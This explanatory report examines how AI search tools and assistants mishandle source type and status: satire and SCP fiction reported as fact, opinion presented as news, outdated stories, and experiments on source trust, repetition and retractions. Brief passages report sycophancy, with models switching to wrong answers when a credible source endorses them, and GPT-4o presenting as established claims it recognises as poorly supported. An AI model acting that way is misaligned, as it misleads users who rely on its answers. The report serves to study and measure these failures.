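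Interim results carry a statistical risk that a summary can easily leave out. Suppose a drug does nothing, and the researchers use the common 5% threshold for significance. If they test the data once, at the end, they have a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect. If they test at five evenly spaced points and announce success the first time a result crosses the threshold, the chance rises to about 14%. Well-run trials avoid this by setting a stricter threshold for the early tests.

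A trial that stops early because the drug seems to work will tend to exaggerate the benefit. The measured effect rises and falls by chance as data come in, and the trial is more likely to stop when the effect looks large. A chatbot that reports only "the drug cut deaths by 30%" may be quoting the interim analysis correctly, but the user also needs to know that the figure was early, how much of the planned data it covered, and whether a final result has come out since.

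Preliminary work can be hard to recognise. Journals often print conference abstracts in special supplements, so an abstract can have a journal's name and a DOI like a full article. An interim report is normally labelled as one, often in the title, but it can't include the trial's outcome. A system has to find a later document to learn that outcome, as with the Supreme Court's temporary order in the Idaho case.

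A warning that a paper is unreviewed can also be out of date, because a preprint usually stays online after a journal has reviewed and published the work. A chatbot that finds the preprint and calls the finding unreviewed has described that version correctly but missed the later review. A chatbot can also make the opposite mistake, citing the journal article for a number that appeared only in the preprint and that the authors later corrected.

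Neither the bixonimania experiment nor the study by Omar and colleagues measured how often AI answers mention that a source is preliminary. A test of this would need preprints that never reached a journal, preprints that did, and ordinary articles, to count both missing and mistaken warnings. Its questions would also have to be about the findings, without mentioning peer review.

An AI system could score perfectly on such a test and still give a bad answer about bixonimania. A user told that the evidence came from an unreviewed preprint might reasonably doubt the 15% rise in pigmentation, but would still believe that somebody had measured it.

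## Satire, fiction and opinion in AI search and news answers

The bixonimania preprints were a trap for AI systems, but most made-up writing on the web is ordinary satire or fiction, published for readers who know what it is. AI search tools have reported satire and fiction as fact, and news assistants often make a similar mistake with opinions.

### The Onion's advice to eat rocks

In May 2024 Google began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model that appear above the ordinary search results. Within days, people were sharing strange examples on social media. Many of the screenshots were fake, but Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that Overviews included advice to eat one to three rocks a day. The idea came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, whose article recommended eating at least one small rock a day, according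 to PC Gamer.

Google explained the error at the end of the month in a post, *AI Overviews: About last week*. Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?", and hardly any serious page discussed the question. Google calls this a data void. One of the few pages that addressed it was the satirical article, republished on the website of a geological software maker. The Overview linked to that page and repeated its advice.

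Google designed Overviews to show only information that top search results support, and this answer met that standard. It would also have passed a software check for whether the cited page contained the claim. The blog posts about bixonimania filled a similar gap, since nobody else had written about the disease.

The republished copy also made the joke harder to filter out. A search engine can exclude a list of known satirical publications, which would include The Onion but not the software company that republished the article. To catch the copy, the system would have had to assess the article's content. It could have done this from general knowledge, since geologists don't recommend eating rocks.

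Google reported making more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions that should not get an Overview and limited the use of satire and humour. It also limited the use of forum posts and other user-written material where they could give misleading advice, such as the suggestion, repeated by another Overview, to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

Withholding an Overview is a reasonable way to handle a question that nobody seriously asks, and the system can do it without recognising a joke. Limiting satire requires identifying it, but Google did not explain how its systems do this or publish a figure for how often Overviews had relied on satire. The post's only error rate, less than one in seven million queries, covers Overviews that broke Google's content policies, for example by being obscene, so it would exclude most wrong answers.

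### SCP monsters described as real

The SCP Foundation is a website where volunteers write horror stories about an invented organisation that captures monsters and supernatural objects. Most of the stories are written as confidential case files, with code numbers and containment procedures. In June 2026, Maggie Harrison Dupré of Futurism reported at least 20 cases in which Google's AI Overviews presented these stories as fact (*Google's AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities Are Real*).

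One search was for SCP-565, or "Ed's Head", a human head that crawls along the seabed like a crab. Without mentioning that the head was fictional, the Overview named the dead man, cited DNA and dental records as proof of his identity, and directed the user to the "official" document.

Another search was for SCP-426, a fictional toaster that makes anyone who mentions it speak as if they were the toaster. The Overview copied this joke, beginning "Hello, I am SCP-426", and described the toaster's victims as if they had existed.

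The SCP site has a prominent disclaimer that its entries are fiction. Some of the Overviews mentioned "lore" or the SCP "universe", which a fan would understand, but very few called the subject fake or fictional.

Google had given no specific response to Harrison Dupré's questions by June 23, according to WinBuzzer's *Google AI Overviews State Some Fiction-Content as Facts* (2026). WinBuzzer reports that later checks could not reproduce one Overview about Ed's Head, and that AI Mode, Google's separate chat-like search, correctly called the head fictional. The Next Web's *Google's AI is confidently telling people that horror fan-fiction monsters are real* (2026) reports that when the website Digital Trends repeated the searches, some answers included the word "fictional". Google may have fixed part of the problem, but the answers may also vary from one search to the next, as they did when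 Harrison Dupré got different Overviews from two identical searches for Ed's Head.

The 20 cases do not give an error rate, because Harrison Dupré does not report how many searches it took to find them. The harm is also hard to judge, because it is often fine to answer a question about a story without saying that the story is fiction. Someone who asks who killed a character in a novel just wants a name. Harrison Dupré accepts that most people who look up an SCP code are probably fans. But some may be children who have seen a frightening clip and want to know whether the monster exists, and the search engine cannot distinguish them from fans by the code alone. Starting the answer with "In a horror story on the SCP Foundation website" would help the child without inconveniencing the fan.

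### What marked the texts as untrue

Readers need to know The Onion to recognize its article as a joke. The name is enough on The Onion's own site, but it was missing or easy to overlook on the software company's site. The SCP stories were still on their own site, which openly labels them as fiction. The bixonimania preprints stated in their body text that they were made up.

An explicit label does not solve the problem by itself, because the system may never pass it to the model. For example, a system that retrieves one story will not retrieve a disclaimer that appears only on the site's front page. The model may also receive the disclaimer and leave it out of its answer. Nobody outside Google can tell which happened with the SCP stories, because Google does not publish the passages its model received.

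The format of the SCP stories also makes them harder to recognize as fiction without a label. They have case numbers and forensic details, which usually indicate an official record. Looking for a second source may not help, because fans make similar material. One AI Overview recommended an animated video of Ed's Head as "highly accurate".

Even without a label, the content should have raised doubts. A language model that can explain human anatomy has enough information to reject the idea of a crawling head. Google's requirement that Overviews stick to what top results support may make the model less likely to use that information. This is only a guess, but it would explain why a rule meant to prevent invented answers did not prevent these.

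### How the BBC and its partners audited news assistants

News organisations publish satire and opinion as well as reporting, so an assistant can make the same mistakes with a trustworthy publisher. The largest test of how assistants handle news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. It covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages.

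The broadcasters put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. They took the questions from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and added a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI systems from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

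Journalists then graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they distinguished opinion from fact. They also checked whether the assistant had added its own opinions that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster. For each criterion, they could record no issues, some issues or significant issues.

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024 and published the results in February 2025. The table compares the two rounds.

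| Share of answers with a significant issue | BBC, December 2024 (362 answers) | BBC, May–June 2025 (237 answers) | All 22 broadcasters, May–June 2025 (2,709 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 51% | 37% | 45% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% | 20% |
| Context | 22% | 13% | 14% |
| Telling opinion from fact | 12% | 3% | 6% |

Sourcing was the most common problem in the larger audit, with significant issues in 31% of answers. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, often because it credited a broadcaster without linking to anything the broadcaster had published. The other three assistants had them in 15% to 24%. All four had problems telling opinion from fact in a similar share of answers, 6% to 8%.

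The 6% average probably understates the problem on questions where opinion matters. Many of the 30 questions, such as where Elon Musk comes from, gave assistants little opinion to confuse with fact. Excluding sourcing issues, journalists found significant issues in 40% of answers about whether Orbán is a dictator and 38% of answers about whether climate change is getting better, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup.

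The BBC's drop from 12% to 3% is encouraging, but 3% of 237 answers is only about seven. The second round also had fewer questions about breaking news, because 22 broadcasters had to agree on the questions well in advance. However, the BBC used paid versions of at least three of the assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, so a switch to better products does not explain the improvement.

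Broadcasters' scores on this criterion ranged from 1% to 17%. The assistants may work better in some languages than in others, but the EBU and BBC acknowledge that some journalists may also have graded more strictly. The journalists were also judging how AI companies treated their own employers' work, and the broadcasters use the results to argue for regulation and more control over their content. The percentages therefore warrant some caution. The individual examples are less affected because the report usually describes both the answer and its source.

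The percentages describe the assistants of mid-2025, when the default models behind ChatGPT and Gemini were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models are now well behind the best available, so the percentages may be too high for today's assistants.

### Opinions and jokes reported as news

When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". The source was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra. Copilot also told Radio-Canada that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. This was the White House's explanation, which several economists had disputed.

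Both errors resemble the legal tools' tendency to report a party's argument as the court's ruling. A news report, like a court opinion, consists largely of other people's statements, and a summary that drops "the White House says" presents a claim as fact.

Sometimes the assistant attributed an opinion to the wrong speaker. Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT" argued that Orbán had undermined democratic institutions. SVT, Sweden's public broadcaster, had reported on criticism of Orbán but had not joined it. Even if every criticism in the answer came from a real critic, this is a serious misstatement because SVT has to be impartial.

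Gemini also treated satire as evidence when Radio France asked it whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It based part of its answer on a comedy segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts" and quoted a crude joke about Musk's arm. It named the programme without identifying it as satire. It also altered the wording of another line and linked to a video from a British newspaper that contained none of the quoted material.

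When Radio France asked Perplexity why people hate Tesla, Perplexity used a satirical column as a source. Its answer included the claim that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostile reactions. That may be true, but the claim came from a joke about French society, and nothing in the otherwise factual answer indicated this.

The request to use Radio France's material may have made these errors more likely, because it narrowed the search to one publisher. The errors also show the limits of rating sources by website. A system that rates all of Radio France as reliable will treat its comedy as reliable too, and one that rates a geological software company as reliable may do the same with the joke on its site. The German broadcaster ARD similarly found assistants citing its user forums instead of its news articles.

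### Old stories presented as current

News also goes out of date. When the BBC asked Copilot whether people should worry about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford". Its source was a BBC article from 2006. The statement may well have been true then, but nearly 20 years later it would mislead anyone wondering whether a vaccine was on the way.

Copilot made a similar mistake with Italy's Rai, explaining what NATO does using a 2014 article and a 2022 video about the alliance's first meeting after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Rai commented that the answer would have been fine the day after that meeting. When Portugal's RTP asked who had won the legislative elections, Copilot gave the 2024 results, although the country had voted again in May 2025, a month before the question.

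A retracted paper's text may give no sign of its retraction, but a news article normally carries its date, which a system can compare with today's without finding any later document. That comparison would have been enough to question the Oxford trial. To tell that the election result was out of date, a system would also have needed a later report, because a 2024 result can stay current for years.

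Some outdated answers did not come from outdated sources. In late May 2025, more than a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT told Finland's Yle that Francis was the current pope. It cited a page on Yle's website for this claim and Wikipedia's article on Yle for the details of his election, which that article did not contain. The model may have been repeating what it learned in training. Copilot also named Francis as the current pope, even though the same answer gave the date of his death.

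Early estimates of a disaster's death toll are a harder case. After the Myanmar earthquake in March 2025, the US Geological Survey's model gave a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Perplexity repeated the range in an answer to Rai and called the figures unconfirmed, but did not explain that they were a forecast made just after the earthquake, not a count of the dead. "Unconfirmed" suggests that officials were still checking a count. Overall, 47% of the answers about the death toll had a significant issue other than sourcing, the second-highest rate of any question.

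### Real entertainment news called fake

A system can also distrust a document because of its type. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) tested this with articles that fact-checkers had classified as real, taken from GossipCop, a collection of mostly celebrity news. Lai compared 1,421 pieces of entertainment gossip, such as a report that two stars were on holiday together, with 379 hard-news articles, such as a report on the toxicology results after the musician Prince's death.

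Four models read each article without access to the web and had to answer "real" or "fake". Every "fake" was therefore a false alarm.

| Model | Entertainment news called fake | Hard news called fake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 10.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 8.8 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely called either kind of article fake and showed no comparable gap. That is a better result, but all the articles compared were real, so it does not show whether these models can recognise fake ones.

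Some extra suspicion of gossip may be justified. Nobody can tell from the text alone whether two celebrities went on holiday together, and a reader who thinks gossip is wrong more often than court reporting has a reason to doubt it more. But the models had to give a verdict, and "fake" is a much stronger claim than "I can't confirm this". Gossip sites also break true stories, which a filter that labels gossip fake would get wrong. In 2009 TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it.

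Lai also tested DeepSeek on 347 fake entertainment articles, and it flagged 51.3% as fake. If one entertainment story in ten were fake, then among 1,000 stories DeepSeek would correctly flag about 51 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag about 158 of the 900 real ones. Roughly three in four of the stories it flagged would be real.

The breathless tone of celebrity news does not seem to be the main reason the models label some of it fake. Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the entertainment articles in the plain style of hard news. DeepSeek still labeled 10% of them fake, while GPT-5.2's rate rose from 22% to 32%. But the rewrites were about 40% shorter, and the lost detail may have made them less convincing, which could have hidden a benefit from the plainer style.

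The models' own explanations suggest other causes. In 35 of the 85 errors Lai examined, the model treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, in some cases also treating entertainment journalism in general as unreliable. In another 21, it treated only the genre as unreliable, and the remaining 29 fitted neither pattern. These counts are only suggestive, because one person did the coding and a model's stated reason may not be the real one.

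DeepSeek did better when told that it was a fact-checker specialising in entertainment news. It changed its verdict to "real" on 77 of 155 articles that it had wrongly called fake, and it caught no fewer fakes. Some of those 77 verdicts might have changed anyway, because DeepSeek also reversed itself on 94 of 249 wrongly flagged articles when Lai only repeated the original request. With GPT-5.2, the fact-checker instruction corrected three errors in a small trial and created seven new ones.

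### Sorting news by type automatically

A separate classifier could identify an article's type before a language model summarises it. The classifier by Milner and colleagues sorts articles into reporting, opinion and satire, with a macro F1 score of 49.2 out of 100 and a micro F1 score of 56.7.

The F1 score for satire falls when the classifier misses satire or labels other articles as satire. Macro F1 is the plain average of the scores for the three types, so satire counts as much as reporting even if it is much rarer. Micro F1 counts every article equally. When each article has exactly one type and gets one label, micro F1 equals the percentage of articles that the classifier labels correctly.

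On a test of 60 opinion pieces, 30 news reports and 10 satirical articles, a program that labels everything "opinion" would be right 60 times, for a micro F1 of 60. It would score 75 on opinion but zero on the other two types, so its macro F1 would be only 25. Milner and colleagues' classifier clearly does more than give every article the same label, but it still mislabels more than four in ten. Used as an automatic filter, it would probably let some satire through and block some legitimate news.

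The categories are also hard to separate. Milner and colleagues define objective reporting partly by how fully it covers the relevant facts and perspectives, and say opinionated news tends to use persuasive or propagandistic techniques. By those definitions, a one-sided news report might count as opinion and a calm, thorough editorial as reporting. The classifier marks the sentences that most influenced its choice, so the journalists and fact-checkers who use it can overrule that choice.

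A large language model may be better at this. Lai used DeepSeek-V3.2 to sort the GossipCop articles into hard news, entertainment gossip, opinion and promotion. On a sample of 400, it agreed with the consensus of two human coders 93% of the time. This test was easier in some respects, since the articles came from a single collection, while Milner and colleagues' figures are averages across nine languages. So DeepSeek could usually identify an article as entertainment news, yet it was more than twice as likely to call a real one fake. Lai's four categories did not include satire, so the 93% does not show whether DeepSeek would recognise an Onion article on a software company's website.

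## Tests that vary the source and hold the claim fixed

Lai compared celebrity gossip with hard news, and Omar and colleagues compared hospital notes with Reddit posts. In both comparisons the claims differed along with the sources, so the results cannot separate the effects of the two. An ordinary accuracy score has the same problem. A model may reject a claim from a retracted paper because it detected the retraction, because it had learned elsewhere that the claim is false, or because it rated the claim as implausible. In the last two cases, it would have rejected the claim even if the paper were sound.

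A researcher can give the model the same claim twice and change only the source. For example, they might credit a statement first to a government agency and then to a social media user, or present a court order with and without the line that marks it as interim. If the two sets of answers differ consistently, the source or the status line must be the cause.

A large difference in a model's answers between sources is not always a good sign, because the model may be trusting a source that is wrong. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) held a question and a wrong answer fixed and varied who endorsed the answer. Models switched to the wrong answer far more often when an apparently credible outside source endorsed it than when the user did.

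### A worked scoring example

In a hypothetical test, researchers collect 100 documents that carry an "interim" notice and make a copy of each without the notice. They ask a model to summarise each of the 200 documents, without mentioning status in the request. The model describes the document as interim in 70 of the summaries where the notice was present and in 15 where it was absent. Its score is the difference, 55 percentage points.

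| Invented model | Mentions interim status, notice present (of 100) | Mentions interim status, notice absent (of 100) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model in the example | 70 | 15 | 55 |
| Adds the caution every time | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Never adds the caution | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds it less often, but never wrongly | 55 | 0 | 55 |

A test that used only the documents with the notice would give the second model the highest score, although that model's warnings carry no information. Scoring by the gap corrects this, but it gives the first and last models the same score. The first model misses 30 interim documents and raises 15 false alarms, while the last misses 45 and raises none. A lawyer might prefer the first and a newspaper the last, so researchers should publish both rates as well as the gap.

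The gap also doesn't show in how many pairs the model was right both times, mentioning the status when the notice was there and not when it was missing. In the example, this could be anywhere from 55 to 70 pairs, depending on how many of the 15 false alarms fall on the same documents as the 70 correct mentions. With only 100 pairs, the gap has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 15 points.

Researchers who delete the notice must also remove every other sign of the document's status. If they cut only the words "preliminary injunction" from the 2022 Idaho order, the opinion would still contain the conclusion that the government "will likely succeed on the merits". A model that inferred from this that the order was interim would be right, but the test would count its answer as a false alarm.

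### An earlier test that left out the source

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied how models choose between conflicting web pages. They used GPT-4 to write contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and collected real paragraphs arguing for "yes" and for "no". Each model read one paragraph from each side and had to answer using only those texts. A paragraph's *win rate* was the share of its pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer.

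Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective did not raise the win rate and sometimes lowered it. Stating at the top that the text was about the question raised it substantially. They concluded that models rely too heavily on relevance and largely ignore features that people use to judge credibility.

This finding concerns how a text is written, because the researchers did not give the models the pages' addresses, publication dates or headings. A model could favour a health agency over a blog only if the paragraph revealed which was which. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are also about three years old. Later experiments gave models the source as well, and those models responded to it.

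### "Whose Facts Win?"

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether the type of source affects which of two conflicting facts a model accepts. They needed equally believable facts that no model could already know, so they started with 373 fictional people, places, organisations and other entities from an existing dataset.

For each entity, they changed one detail at a time. They moved numbers such as a budget by up to 20% or by a fixed amount, and replaced details such as a profession with plausible alternatives. One of the researchers checked every alternative by hand and removed highly implausible ones, such as a married child. This produced 7,440 pairs of descriptions, each pair differing in one detail. The descriptions were plain tables, so writing style could not influence the choice.

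The researchers also invented the sources, to avoid measuring opinions about real newspapers or agencies. There were four types:

- government agencies, such as the civil registry of a fictional town
- newspapers, with names such as "The Herald" preceded by a fictional place
- individual people with common American names
- social media users with names such as @GrantedMortal7505.

The researchers tested 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models ranged from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each model saw two conflicting tables and had to choose between answers A and B. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer, first without sources and then with them. If the probability of A rose from 50% to 65% when A was attributed to a government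 agency and B to a social media user, the preference for the agency would be 15 percentage points. The researchers repeated every question with the tables in the opposite order, because models often favour one position.

All 13 models preferred a fact with a source to one marked "No source available". When both facts had sources, the models overall ranked government first and newspapers second, with people and social media users below them. Eleven of the models preferred both government and newspapers to either people or social media users. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

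Nothing in the tables settled which fact was true, so a cautious reader might decline to choose. In a further test, the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", but eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%, even when they could see the sources. The ranking of sources stayed the same for 11 of the models.

### What happened when a weaker source was repeated

Schuster and colleagues then set one government agency against social media users in three arrangements. The table shows how much each arrangement shifted the models' preference, compared with having one source on each side.

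| Support for the social media version | Average change in preference | Version the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |

A second supporter had little effect when the information appeared only once. Printing the same user's table twice had almost as much effect as adding a second user with a second table, though it added no evidence. Most of the change therefore came from repetition rather than the number of people who agreed.

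The original preference could also be small. Gemma 3 4B favoured a government agency over a social media user by only 3.4 points, so even a modest repetition effect would reverse it. The experiment does not show what the models would do in ordinary use, where they can reason before answering and the two claims are rarely equally plausible. But search results often repeat one another, as when a dozen websites copy one news agency's report of an interim ruling. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites a benchmark in which research agents favoured evidence that they saw early or repeatedly.

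In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested whether newer models can distinguish repetition from independent confirmation. In one experiment, they wrote 100 sets of web pages about fictional subjects, all in the same neutral style, and made two versions of each set. The citations led back to a single origin in one version and to two independent origins in the other. Only two citations differed between the versions. A separate model judged whether each answer presented the claim as established fact.

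| Model | Claims presented as established, one origin (of 100) | Claims presented as established, two origins (of 100) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 | 89 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Of the 12 models tested, GPT-5.5 came close to the ideal result, GPT-4o behaved like a model that never adds a caution, and six others had gaps of 11 points or less.

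Haiku's result shows why the wording has to stay the same. In a different experiment, where the original page also sounded unreliable (for example, because its anonymous author admitted to guessing), Haiku presented only 2 of 100 claims as established. With neutral wording and a single origin, the figure was 68. Haiku had evidently been reacting more to the unreliable wording than to the lack of a second source.

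### Real names and the fit between source and claim

Tests with real publishers can reflect a publisher's reputation as well as its type, because a model may have learned both. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models act as agents that choose products, hotels and scholarly works from search results. They paired results that met the same requirements and swapped the websites' names, leaving the titles and contents unchanged. In scholarly search, the models chose the same item 9 to 21 percentage points more often under a favoured website's name than under a disfavoured one's.

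This preference could outweigh quality. When the worse of two items came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the typical model chose the worse item 68% of the time, counting only cases where it chose exactly one of the two. With the sites reversed, it chose the worse item 2% of the time.

A model can favour a respected publisher without recognising what type of document it is reading. Tay used a retracted paper on mentorship from *Nature Communications*, and a model that relied on the journal's name would have had less reason to check for a retraction.

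The effect of a source also depends on the claim. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*) gave models papers with matching content under different journals' names. Models chose papers labelled *NEJM*, a medical journal, 96% of the time for health topics and 19% for computer vision. This is sensible, since a medical journal's name is weak evidence of the quality of computer vision research.

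*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) attributed the same vague New Age statements to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People found the scientist more credible, but the models favoured the spiritual leader in 10 of 12 combinations of model and question format. When the researchers rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, the preference shifted to the scientist, though the statements were just as empty. A test built on one kind of claim may therefore poorly predict how a model treats the same source when the claim is of another kind.

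### Naming the type, mentioning it and acting on it

A paired test can measure three different things, depending on what the researchers ask. With the Supreme Court's January 2024 order in the Idaho case, they could measure whether a model:

- *names the type or status when asked*, by answering "What kind of order is this?" correctly
- *mentions it unasked*, by explaining in a general summary that the stay was temporary
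- *changes its conclusion*, by declining to answer "yes" when a user asks whether the Court ruled that Idaho's ban was lawful.

When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about the sources of 100 poorly supported claims, it identified the weakness in 97, but in its ordinary answers it presented 72 of the same claims as established. Schuster and colleagues also asked their models directly which source was more credible and compared the replies with the models' earlier choices. The stated preference was in the same direction and significantly stronger in 139 of 195 comparisons, and in the opposite direction in 38.

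Thelwall's direct questions about retractions and the earlier requests for quality ratings went to different models, so the results cannot show how often a model recognises that a paper was retracted but doesn't take this into account when rating it. Measuring that would require making both requests to the same model about the same papers.

Measuring a changed conclusion is the hardest, because researchers first have to decide whether the conclusion should change. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, argue that in fact-checking it often should not. Their systems judged claims using evidence labelled as high or low trust. The researchers swapped the labels without changing the evidence or the sources' names. In their view, a lower label should make a system less confident and more likely to search again, but the verdict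 should follow the evidence, because labels can be wrong, out of date or tampered with.

Swapping the labels on passages moved confidence and searching in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. But it also changed 4% to 23% of confident verdicts from Qwen3 models, and 16% to 50% of those from Veri-R1, a model trained for fact-checking. In one example, a system accepted a claim that US immigration authorities had removed thousands of gang members. After the labels on two passages from the agency's own website were changed from high to low, it answered that there was not enough information.

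Su and colleagues acknowledge that that second answer is defensible, since a system might reasonably withhold a verdict when it has only low-trust sources. Most of the changes were of this kind. Reversals between "supported" and "refuted" are harder to justify, and they made up 13% to 40% of the changes in the main test.

Their rule works better for general reliability labels than for legal or publication status. If a higher court has overruled a case, a system should stop presenting the case's holding as current law, however clearly the opinion states it. Retractions are less straightforward because other studies may support the same finding.

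Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested this with simple puzzles in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* In one, a model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B had priority and the highest score. The researchers then withdrew the statement about priority, so B was still the right choice, but now because of the score.

Ten open-weight models at first answered nearly every puzzle of this type correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right in 93.1% of cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7% of cases where it should stay the same. Letting them reason briefly raised their accuracy on the unchanged cases to 74.5%. A test that included only cases where the answer should change would have made these models look reliable. A test of retractions should therefore include both kinds of case, such as a finding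 that rested entirely on the retracted paper and one that several sound trials also support.

### How benchmarks for research agents score sources

Research agents search the web over many steps and write long, cited reports. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) scores these reports on their quality, the number of citations and the share of citations that support the attached claims. Perplexity's agent had the highest citation accuracy of the four main agents tested, at 90.2%. Google's scored 81.4% but provided more than three times as many citations. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) still used this benchmark in October 2026. The benchmark's citation check tests whether a page supports a claim, so a report that accurately repeats a retracted paper would pass.

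In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,996 sources that 12 AI and search systems returned for 100 questions, and a language model rated each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Three concern the content: relevance, accuracy and neutrality. The other five are freshness, the author's accountability, the owner's accountability, the website's authority and the clarity of the layout. GPT-5's sources scored highest, at 89.1 out of 100, and those from the search tool Tavily scored lowest, at 78.3.

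Freshness is the closest of the eight qualities to a document's status, but the automatic grader judged it less accurately than any other. Its freshness scores differed from human grades by an average of 0.91 points on 45 pages. *SourceBench* also doesn't score what the answer says about a page, so an opinion column would lose marks for neutrality even if the answer clearly called it an opinion.

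In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) scored both how models choose sources and how they use them. They gave ten models with web search 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and evaluated 761,495 citations. One score depends on the type of source and the subject, so a personal blog may be suitable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. A second compares the sentence in the answer with the cited page, and a third rates whether the page's purpose, such as selling something, suits the question.

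By these measures, 27.1% of citations came from unsuitable types of source, and 30.6% misrepresented the source or attributed to it something it did not contain. The two problems tended to affect different models. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time but misrepresented 42.3% of what it cited. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. GPT-5's first place in *SourceBench* is therefore weak evidence of how accurately it reports the pages it chooses.

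*DREAM* (2026) evaluates research agents on source quality and on whether the cited text supports their claims. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) ranks sources by quality when it builds its answer key, and some of its tasks require agents to identify conflicts between sources. But *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey from August, found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the supporting passage and the reliability of the source. Seo and colleagues come close, but they tested models with web search instead of full research agents, and their suitability score doesn't account for a source's status. On a legal question, the Supreme Court's January 2024 order would probably score high as an official source, even if the answer didn't mention that the Court later vacated it.

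Paired documents could fill this gap, but they are hard to add to a benchmark that uses the live web because researchers cannot remove an interim notice from a court's website. Researchers would have to give the agent stored copies of the pages and control what its searches return.

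## Training and instructing models to take account of the source

In the tests described above, GPT-4o could identify a poorly supported claim when asked and still present it as established. Developers can try to close that gap by changing how a model learns from text, training it to answer from labelled documents, or adding instructions to the prompt. Researchers have tried all three, mostly with small models and simple labels such as "low credibility". None of the experiments below taught a model to recognise an interim order, a retraction or a joke, so they don't show that a model can learn to tell what kind of document a source is.

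### Random tags for reliable and unreliable sources

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn during training to absorb more from one source than from another. They fine-tuned (trained further) Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on definitions of made-up names. In the definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, "xyz" is the made-up name for Cleopatra and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for the source. The tags were random strings, so the model could not already associate them with truth or falsehood.

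The first stage trained the model on definitions and, as separate examples, on questions and answers about the same aliases. The answers always matched definitions with one tag and never matched those with the other. For example, if a definition with the first tag linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". A definition with the second tag might link "abc" to Socrates, while the answers placed "abc" in the United Kingdom. The model could therefore predict the answers better by relying on definitions with the first tag and ignoring those with the second.

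In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. Nothing in this stage showed which tag to rely on. When later asked about the new aliases, the model answered more questions correctly if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The first stage had therefore changed how much the model learned from new text. The effect was small, but it persisted over 20 repetitions and also appeared in other model families.

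As a control, the second stage included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen before. When the researchers asked directly whose alias a name was, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one, and they could not explain why. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the model distinguished the two original tags than that it learned to trust the reliable one.

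The researchers also varied how often the tags were right. When each tag was right half the time, the model treated them the same. When each was right 95% of the time, the model followed the tag even where it was wrong. It absorbed the few false definitions with the reliable tag more than the few true ones with the unreliable tag, although the questions and answers in its training data contradicted the false ones.

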